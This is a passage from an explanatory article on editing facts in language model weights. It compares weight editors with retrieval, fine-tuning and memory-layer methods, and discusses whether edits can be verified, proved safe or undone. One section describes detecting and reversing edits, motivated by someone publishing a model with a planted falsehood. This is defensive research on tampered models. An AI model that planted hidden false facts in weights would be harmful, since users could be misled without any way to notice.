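| Pruning (SparseGPT) | 91 | 87 |
| Pruning (Wanda) | 95 | 71 |
| Quantization (AWQ) | 93 | 92 |
| Quantization (GPTQ) | 84 | 81 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 97 | 96 |
| Unlearning (gradient difference) | 93 | 53 |
| Unlearning (gradient ascent) | 48 | 0 |

Gradient ascent did so badly because it damages the whole model. For the other methods, no order was always best. Editing after pruning generally worked better than editing before it. Editing worked better before quantization with GPTQ, but after quantization with AWQ.

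A general test wouldn't have revealed these losses. Changing the order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied had almost no effect on the model's MMLU score, but it changed the edits' success rate by 24 percentage points. Anyone who compresses or fine-tunes an edited model therefore has to test the edited facts again.

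## Do other ways of updating a model work better than editing its weights?

The railway could keep its child age limit in a settings file that the booking program reads each time it sells a ticket. It could then change the limit by editing one number in the file, without changing the program. People can update a language model similarly by keeping new facts in a separate store and adding them to the prompt when they are relevant to a question. They can also attach a small memory to the model, train the model further in the ordinary way, or build it from the start with a part that is meant to be changed.

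### Looking the fact up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds the stored texts most similar to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared RAG with weight editing on a large scale. For this they built WikiBigEdit, the benchmark used in some of the longest editing runs described earlier. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs, in eight batches, made from changes between snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. The questions range from general ones, such as which continent Krasnodar is in, to obscure ones, such as who Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor was.

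Their RAG system stored all the questions with their answers and added the two most similar pairs to each prompt. They also fine-tuned models on one batch after another with LoRA. In a second version, they moved the model only a quarter of the way towards the newly trained weights after each batch, which they call merging. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Original question (%) | Rephrased (%) | Asked in character (%) | Two facts combined (%) | Unrelated fact (%) |
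|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| RAG | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

The scores in the first row look too high for a model that hasn't learned the new facts, and Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved before any update. The scores probably include credit for partly correct answers. RAG's 99.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because the store contains the test question word for word. The next two columns are fairer tests. For "asked in character", GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question as a pirate, a detective or a caveman might put it, and RAG still did far better than fine-tuning.

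ROME and MEMIT did much worse. Both ruined Llama 2 7B within a few hundred edits when the edits were made one at a time. The model didn't collapse when MEMIT made 10,000 edits in one batch, but it scored lower than before the edits. These results don't cover newer editors such as Ma and colleagues' StableEdit, which still worked after 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit.

RAG hardly helped with questions that combine two facts. For example, a question might combine the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions easily misses the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of these questions, and even when it did, the models seldom combined them. RAG also did worse on older facts as the store filled up, and it roughly doubled the time a model needed to answer.

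With RAG, the score on unrelated facts rose by nearly ten points, so some of those answers must have changed. Thede and colleagues say that RAG leaves other knowledge alone because it changes no weights, but the system adds two stored pairs to every prompt, relevant or not. These pairs may show the model what style of answer the benchmark requires.

### When does a stored fact apply?

A better system would use a stored fact only for questions that the fact bears on. Three well-known editors keep the original weights, add a memory beside them, and make this decision in different ways:

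- SERAC trains a classifier to compare each question with the stored edits. If one matches, a smaller second model answers with that edit in its input. Otherwise the original model answers.
- GRACE works inside one layer. For each edit it stores a hidden state $k$, a replacement output and a radius $\varepsilon$. If the hidden state $h$ for a new input is close enough to the stored one, meaning $\|h-k\| \le \varepsilon$, the layer returns the replacement.
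- WISE makes its edits in a copy of one MLP matrix. It measures how differently the copy and the original respond to an input, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold.

GRACE's rule shows why an edit can have near-perfect specificity but generalize poorly. With a tiny radius, the memory almost never applies, so it leaves unrelated answers unchanged but also misses most paraphrases. A larger radius covers more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions. If an unrelated question produces a hidden state closer to $k$ than a paraphrase does, any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the unrelated question.

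Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) tested GRACE alongside their own editor, LightEdit, in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. LightEdit stores new facts as text and retrieves the five most similar to the question. A separate language model, trained on 1,000 examples, then judges whether each fact is relevant to the question. If none is, the original model answers without them. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the relevant facts to the prompt and makes the old answer's first token less likely, because the model may still give the answer it learned in training.

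The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits, made one after another. "Unrelated" is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same, so the unedited model scores 100%.

| Method | zsRE edits (%) | zsRE paraphrases (%) | zsRE unrelated (%) | CounterFact edits (%) | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | CounterFact unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.5 | 27.0 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 |
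| AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 57.3 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 53.3 |
| GRACE | 28.5 | 27.1 | 100 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| LightEdit | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 81.4 | 97.8 |

GRACE's perfect scores on unrelated questions mean little, because its memory hardly ever took effect. GRACE failed even on most of the prompts used to make the edits, where the model's hidden state should match the stored one. This odd result suggests a problem with how the test ran GRACE, but its QAEdit scores were just as poor.

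LightEdit depends heavily on its relevance check. Without it, the zsRE score for unrelated questions fell from 99.7% to 46.1%, although the edits worked nearly as often. The whole procedure took only slightly longer per answer than a model with edited weights (0.20 seconds versus 0.18). However, these tests used only 1,000 facts, and Jung and colleagues warn that the check may take longer as more facts are stored.

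A relevance check can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions. RECIPE, an earlier editor that trains its own retrieval system, scored 91.6% on zsRE paraphrases but 50.5% on the corresponding questions from RippleEdits, which differ from its training data.

### Ordinary fine-tuning, done properly

Editing papers have usually treated fine-tuning as a weak method that new editors easily outperform. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes the weak results to how those papers ran fine-tuning. Their experiments trained the model on one fact at a time until it had learned it, without returning to earlier ones, so later facts overwrote them. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list several times and averages each weight change over a group of examples.

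The first correction alone, going through the whole list repeatedly, raised one fine-tuning method's success rate after 1,000 zsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% for Mistral 7B. The models still lost general abilities, but averaging over groups of facts greatly reduced that loss.

The researchers then fine-tuned 160 different parts of Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Nearly all of them could learn the facts, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in many layers. The choice of part mattered more for side effects. Changing a single MLP matrix in a later layer usually did the least damage to general abilities, while changes to earlier layers generalized better to paraphrases.

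The paper's method, LocFT-BF, combines all three choices. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits, with the model generating its answers without teacher forcing.

| Editor | zsRE edits (%) | zsRE paraphrases (%) | CounterFact edits (%) | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | WikiBigEdit edits (%) | WikiBigEdit paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
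| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 64.7 | 51.2 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 98.9 | 73.8 |

The model's average on five tests of general ability was 57.3% before the LocFT-BF edits and about 57% afterwards. LocFT-BF took less than a second per edit, compared with more than ten for AlphaEdit. It also works on much larger models than most editing papers use. After 100,000 zsRE edits, Qwen2.5-72B gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edits and 57.6% of paraphrases. Its average on general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

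There are two reasons for caution. The first is that LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together, whereas the other editors receive them in sequence. When a new correction arrives, the researchers suggest adding it to the list and fine-tuning again, or waiting until several have accumulated. This is workable, but it's closer to MEMIT's single large batch than to a long series of patches. The second is that the comparison tests general abilities but not answers about neighbouring subjects, where Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most harm. A model edited to place one Seattle building in Paris could keep its score on school mathematics and still wrongly place many other Seattle buildings there.

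LocFT-BF usually changes one MLP matrix, as ROME does. It is an alternative to the formulas that locate-and-edit methods use to compute a change, but it still patches a fact by changing a few weights.

### Models with a part made for changes

Editing an ordinary model means changing matrices that process every token. Some newer models contain memory layers, which use only a tiny part of their weights for each token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in Geva and colleagues' account of MLP neurons. For each token, the layer runs four parallel searches, selects the 32 best-matching keys in each, and combines their values.

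Training all the slots that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot $i$ by how specific it is to the new text:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $N$ is a number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the experiments), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time for single facts.

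Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one by one and measured how well it still answered questions from another set, Natural Questions. Its score on that set fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning. Part of this difference comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They picked the better optimizer for each method, which was plain gradient descent for sparse memory fine-tuning and AdamW for the other two. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's score fell by only about a third, but it also learned fewer of the new facts.

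The slots also give a rough idea of where a fact is. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, 169 slots were active in the question and in every paraphrase, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. A fact is therefore spread over several slots, but 25 out of a million is a much smaller target than the 10 million weights in a GPT-2 XL matrix.

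Most models have no memory layers. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the model on medical exam questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 34.4% to 36.9%, compared with 39.0% for LoRA and 39.8% for full fine-tuning. On general trivia, accuracy stayed at about 25% with sparse memory but fell to 19.3% with LoRA and 16.3% with full fine-tuning. Sparse memory forgot less than the other two methods but also learned less. It worked only when the memory was added beside the existing MLP layers. Replacing those layers, as the same researchers had done in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), lowered trivia accuracy by five to eight points. The researchers describe the work as still in progress, and the model is very small.

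A different kind of memory is already in some larger models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At each token, the model looks up stored vectors for the short phrases that end there, such as "Space Needle" and "the Space Needle". Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edit facts by changing only these vectors. They have the model write several wordings of the fact and find a change at the subject's last token that produces the new answer after all of them. They then divide this change among the phrases by minimizing

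$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

$A$ records which phrases appear in which wordings, $B$ contains the wanted changes, and row $u_j$ of $U$ is the change to phrase $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases because they appear in more unrelated texts.

A small example shows why using several wordings matters. Suppose each vector is a single number and the intended change is 1. Every wording contains "Space Needle", with a penalty of 1, and a longer phrase of its own, with a penalty of 0.1. If the editor uses one wording, "Space Needle" changes by only 0.08 and the longer phrase by 0.83, so a new wording that shares only "Space Needle" gets 8% of the intended change. With ten wordings, "Space Needle" changes by 0.48 because it contributes to all ten targets.

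On CounterFact, EngramEdit succeeded on 99.5% of edits and 97.0% of paraphrases, while the next-best method reached 67.1% on paraphrases. Specificity fell from 86.8% before the edits to 85.2% after. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, EngramEdit was almost three times as accurate as the next-best method when the model wrote out its reasoning.

This memory comes closer than a matrix to the condition in the railway's code, because changing a vector has no effect on a text that doesn't contain its phrase. But every text that mentions the Space Needle contains the phrase, so an edit could still spoil other answers about the tower. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't test for this. The model would also look up different vectors for a nickname, so the edit wouldn't apply there unless one of the wordings had included that nickname.

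Other researchers take facts out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains models to look facts up in a database with rows of subjects, relations and objects, which an ordinary transformer lacks. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rows with short pieces of text. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special token, and the hidden state at that token serves as the search query. The model never has to predict the facts themselves during training, so training does little to make it memorize them. A model with only 360 million parameters scored about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions.

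An editor could correct such a model by changing the text in its store, which people can read. But the store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, one for each place where a fact appears in the text, so correcting a well-known fact may mean changing hundreds of entries.

### What weight edits still offer

For a growing list of facts, the evidence favours retrieval, or looking facts up, over editing weights. Lin and colleagues, whose own method changes weights, call retrieval the natural solution for factual questions today. They doubt that it suits skills such as coding, where it's hard to know what to look up, but locate-and-edit methods aren't designed for skills either. However, Slocum and colleagues found that a model may stop using facts given in its prompt when it is told to doubt them.

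A weight edit has the advantage of becoming part of the model. It needs no separate store of facts, no search and no extra text in the prompt, so the edited model answers as fast as the original. Anyone who downloads the model gets the correction too, whereas a fact in a company's retrieval system helps only people who use that system. Editing takes little computation, but this no longer distinguishes locate-and-edit methods, since LocFT-BF and UltraEdit are faster per fact when inserting many facts.

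Weight edits are also useful for studying how models work, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments with invented families. But Wang and Veitch's results show that such evidence can easily mislead.

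## Can a weight edit be verified, proved safe or undone?

A second programmer can review the correction to the railway's booking program before it is released. The correction changes `age <= 12` to `age < 12`, and for whole-number ages the two conditions differ only at 12. The reviewer can tell without running the program that no thirteen-year-old's fare will change. The railway also keeps the old version so it can undo the change.

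A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL is a list of 8,000 numbers. Nobody could tell by reading them that the model now gives Paris as the Space Needle's location, let alone what else the edit changed.

### What the weights reveal

Someone with both the original and the edited model can work out part of the edit. Subtracting one matrix from the other leaves ROME's change, a column multiplied by a row. The row is a multiple of $C^{-1}k_*$, so multiplying it by $C$ gives the direction of the edited key. For Ana's edit in the two-number example, the row is $(0.4, 1.6)$. Multiplying it by $C$ gives $(1.6, 1.6)$, which points the same way as her key, $(1,1)$. A reviewer could compare this direction with the keys of many subjects to find a match. This might identify the Space Needle as the edited subject, but it wouldn't show which other answers had changed.

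In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to identify edits from the edited model alone, because someone could publish a model with a planted falsehood. They made hundreds of single edits to a model and trained one of its layers to output the new answer when given an edited matrix and five meaningless tokens. On new ROME edits, the trained layer recovered the inserted answer 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

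Recovering "Paris" doesn't reveal the rest of the edited fact. A separate classifier chose the right relation out of 30 for 64.9% of edits to GPT-2 XL but only 26.6% of edits to Llama 3 8B, and the researchers didn't try to recover the subject. The training matrices also came from editing the original model, and anyone who has that model can find the change by subtracting its weights from the edited ones.

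The method failed on AlphaEdit, recovering the new answer for less than 3% of edits. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights, which would mean that gentler edits are harder to find.

Checking whether a particular fact has been edited is easier, but someone has to suspect that fact first. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that classifiers can use a model's hidden states and output probabilities to reliably tell edited facts from unedited ones, in tests with two models and four editing methods.

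### Turning a repair into a linear program

Researchers have also tried to prove that a changed network meets a specification. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, define two versions of this problem. Point repair limits the output for each input in a finite list. Region repair, which they call polytope repair, limits the output for each of the infinitely many inputs in a continuous region.

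Both are hard in an ordinary network because changing a weight can have two effects. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Changing a weight alters the numbers that active units pass on, but it can also switch units on or off, which changes the formula for the output.

Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the output, and the repair changes only one of its layers. Because the repair doesn't change which units are on, the output depends linearly on the changes to that layer.

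In their example, a small network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network $N'$ should return between −1 and −0.8 for the first and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are changes to three weights, the first output becomes $-0.5(1+\Delta_2)$ and the second becomes $1.5(\Delta_3-\Delta_2)+\Delta_4-1$. The requirements then simplify to

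$$0.6 \le \Delta_2 \le 1$$
$$0.8 \le 1.5(\Delta_3-\Delta_2)+\Delta_4 \le 1$$

Finding the smallest changes that satisfy such inequalities is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Here the smallest changes are $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$, which give outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If no changes satisfy the inequalities, the software proves that none exist.

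Region repair reduces to the same problem if the network's output is made of straight pieces. Suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5, and the graph's only corner in that range is at 1. A straight line stays between two limits if both its ends do, so we only need to check the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Setting $\Delta_2 = -0.2$ gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which proves that the output stays within the limits over the whole range.

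Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired three networks. The last column gives the loss on inputs outside the specification.

| Network's task | Parameters | What the repair covered | Loss on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photos | 727,626 | 752 photos | Accuracy on ordinary photos fell 5.3 points from 93.6% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 88,010 | 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy copy | Accuracy on clear digits fell 2.4 points from 96.5% |
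| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,350 | 10 two-dimensional slices of the possible situations | None in 5,466 test cases |

Every repair in the table met its specification completely, as the method guarantees when it finds a solution. For the 752 photos, it found a solution in seven of the ten layers tried, proved that two layers had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Fine-tuning on the same photos lowered accuracy by 13.4 to 15.4 points. The repairs also helped with similar errors outside the specification. For example, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4%.

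The proof doesn't cover that improvement or the losses in the last column. It also shows that the weight change is the smallest possible in that layer, but a small change can still have a large effect on behaviour.

### Has proof reached language models?

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and DistilBERT text classifiers using a list of errors to fix and a list of protected inputs whose labels had to stay the same. All the repaired models got everything on both lists right. But even with 800 reviews protected, DistilBERT's accuracy on other reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 99.2% to 83.8%. Without a protected list, general accuracy fell to near zero.

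Classifiers choose from a few labels, whereas a generative model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The same group extended the approach to generative models of up to 3 billion parameters in *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), to make them produce less toxic text about demographic groups. FORGE finds the token most responsible for making a continuation toxic and looks for a harmless alternative. One version then changes the model's output matrix, which turns the last hidden state $h$ into a score for each token, so that

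$$(w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{toxic}})^{\top} h \ge 0.1$$

where $w_{\text{safe}}$ and $w_{\text{toxic}}$ are the matrix rows for the two tokens. With $h$ fixed, this requirement is linear in the weights and can be met exactly. Similar inequalities protect the model's choices at selected positions in neutral text.

FORGE then regenerates the whole continuation and discards the change if a toxicity classifier's score has risen by more than 0.02. It can make up to 15 repairs per prompt, so this rule alone would allow a total rise of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests on five models, however, repairs based on a few dozen prompts cut average toxicity on 1,886 other prompts by 71 to 90%, while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6 to 20%.

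The exact guarantee covers only the chosen positions with the hidden state held fixed, so it does not extend to a reworded prompt, which produces a different hidden state. For a factual edit, such a guarantee would ensure that the model ranks "Paris" above "Seattle" after one exact prompt, which ROME already achieves almost every time. It would not cover paraphrases or other questions about the tower, where failures usually occur.

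Two other approaches aim for broader guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that a skill has been removed or preserved for all token sequences and for a range of small changes to the vectors that represent them, but only in small models. *BlockCert* (2025) tries to make guarantees easier to obtain by limiting them to a stated set of prompts. Its experiments include a model of 3 billion parameters, but it presents bounding an edit's side effects only as a possible use.

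### Undoing an edit

A company that has kept the original weights can always go back to them, as Cloudflare went back to its earlier code. It can also store the weight change and subtract it later. This restores the original matrix, apart from rounding errors, if nothing else has changed it.

Later edits complicate this, because an editor computes each one for a matrix that already contains the earlier ones. Suppose Ben edits the matrix Ana has already edited, instead of his own copy. The company then decides that Ana's edit was a mistake and subtracts it.

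| State of the matrix | Output for Ana's key | Output for Ben's key; target $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1,\,1)$ | $(1,\,-1)$ |
| After Ana's edit | $(3,\,1)$ | $(-0.2,\,-1)$ |
| After Ben's edit as well | $(2.28,\,-0.2)$ | $(1,\,1)$ |
| After subtracting Ana's edit | $(0.28,\,-0.2)$ | $(2.2,\,1)$ |

Ana's edit had lowered the first output for Ben's key by 1.2, so Ben's edit raised it by 1.2 to compensate. That correction remains after the company subtracts Ana's edit, so the output is now 1.2 too high and Ben's edit is spoiled. Software has a similar problem when newer code relies on a change that someone wants to undo.

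The batch-equivalent method avoids this problem. If the company has stored Ana's key and gap, it can take them out of the running totals and rebuild the matrix as it would have been without her edit.

Without the original weights or a record of the change, recovery is only approximate. Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into the same simple parts that Zhang and colleagues used to study collapse, then removed the strongest ones. This works if the edit dominates those parts. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest part pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME edit (similarity 0.98), but in Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20. The table shows how often removing the best number of parts, $k$, restored the original model's next token after a single edit.

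| Editor | Model | Parts removed per matrix | Original token restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 54.9 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best $k$ by comparing the results with the original model, which a real user wouldn't have. Llama kept its general abilities when they removed 15 parts to reverse ROME edits, but that doesn't show that it would keep them after losing 2,162 parts, more than half of the matrix's total.

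Removing the strongest parts also removes every edit, including good ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to undo only the unwanted edits. It shrinks individual numbers within the strongest parts, and learns which ones to shrink by making the model's answers about the unwanted facts resemble those of a model with these parts removed. The paper compares this method with using AlphaEdit to edit the unwanted facts back towards the same answers.

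The table shows results from undoing 50 of 100 edits to Llama 3 8B. "Restored" is how often the model's next token for a fact whose edit was undone matched the original model's. "Kept" is how often the next token for the other 50 facts stayed the same.

| Edits to undo | Restored, selective (%) | Restored, re-editing (%) | Kept, selective (%) | Kept, re-editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 76 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
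| MEMIT, CounterFact | 59 | 59 | 55 | 77 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 50 | 51 | 57 | 79 |
| ROME, zsRE | 73 | 61 | 87 | 86 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 47 | 38 | 49 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 41 | 40 | 49 | 46 |

On CounterFact, plain re-editing restored the original answers at least as well as the selective method and did less damage to the other edits. The selective method did better on zsRE, but with MEMIT and AlphaEdit it still changed about half of the answers it should have kept. The reversal didn't produce all of the restoration on CounterFact, because 21 to 28% of those tokens already matched the original model's beforehand.

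Undoing one edit at a time is safer. In GPT-2 XL, edited with AlphaEdit on facts from zsRE, the selective method kept 94.6% of the other answers when it undid one edit and 77% when it undid 50. Jiang and colleagues assume that somebody knows which facts to undo, so mistakes in detecting edits would add to these losses.

### Aren't tests enough?

Most software has no proof of correctness either. Programmers review and test it before release, and the Firefox study shows how often bugs still get through. Demanding a proof from people who edit language models would be unfair if a good set of tests would be enough.

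*Certified Mechanistic Edits* proves that no finite, fixed set of tests of a model's outputs alone can certify that a skill is gone, because the model could fail on exactly the tested inputs and keep the skill everywhere else. The same limit applies to any program tested only from the outside, but programmers can also look inside a program and use what they find to choose their tests.

At the railway, a programmer can search for every part of the program that calls `child_fare`. The search finds the website, the ticket machines and the family ticket, but not the seat reservations, so those don't need retesting. Because the change is at age 12, the programmer can test the affected parts with ages 11, 12 and 13. This method can miss an indirect connection, but it reduces an enormous number of possible tests to a few that are likely to matter.

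A weight edit shifts the matrix's output for nearly every key, so testers can rule out almost no questions as unaffected. Even if the edit was about a tower in Seattle, they can't assume that answers about cooking or tax law stayed the same. The usual specificity tests also miss many changes in what a model writes.

Testers can still choose better tests than random ones, starting with questions that are about the edited subject or that follow a mention of it. For a ROME edit, they could also run a large collection of ordinary text through the model and use the share formula to find the keys that receive the most of the change. This takes little computation and would find affected texts that nobody would have thought to test. They would still have to compare the original and edited models' answers, because a large shift in one matrix's output may leave the answer unchanged, and a small shift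 may change it if two words were almost equally likely.
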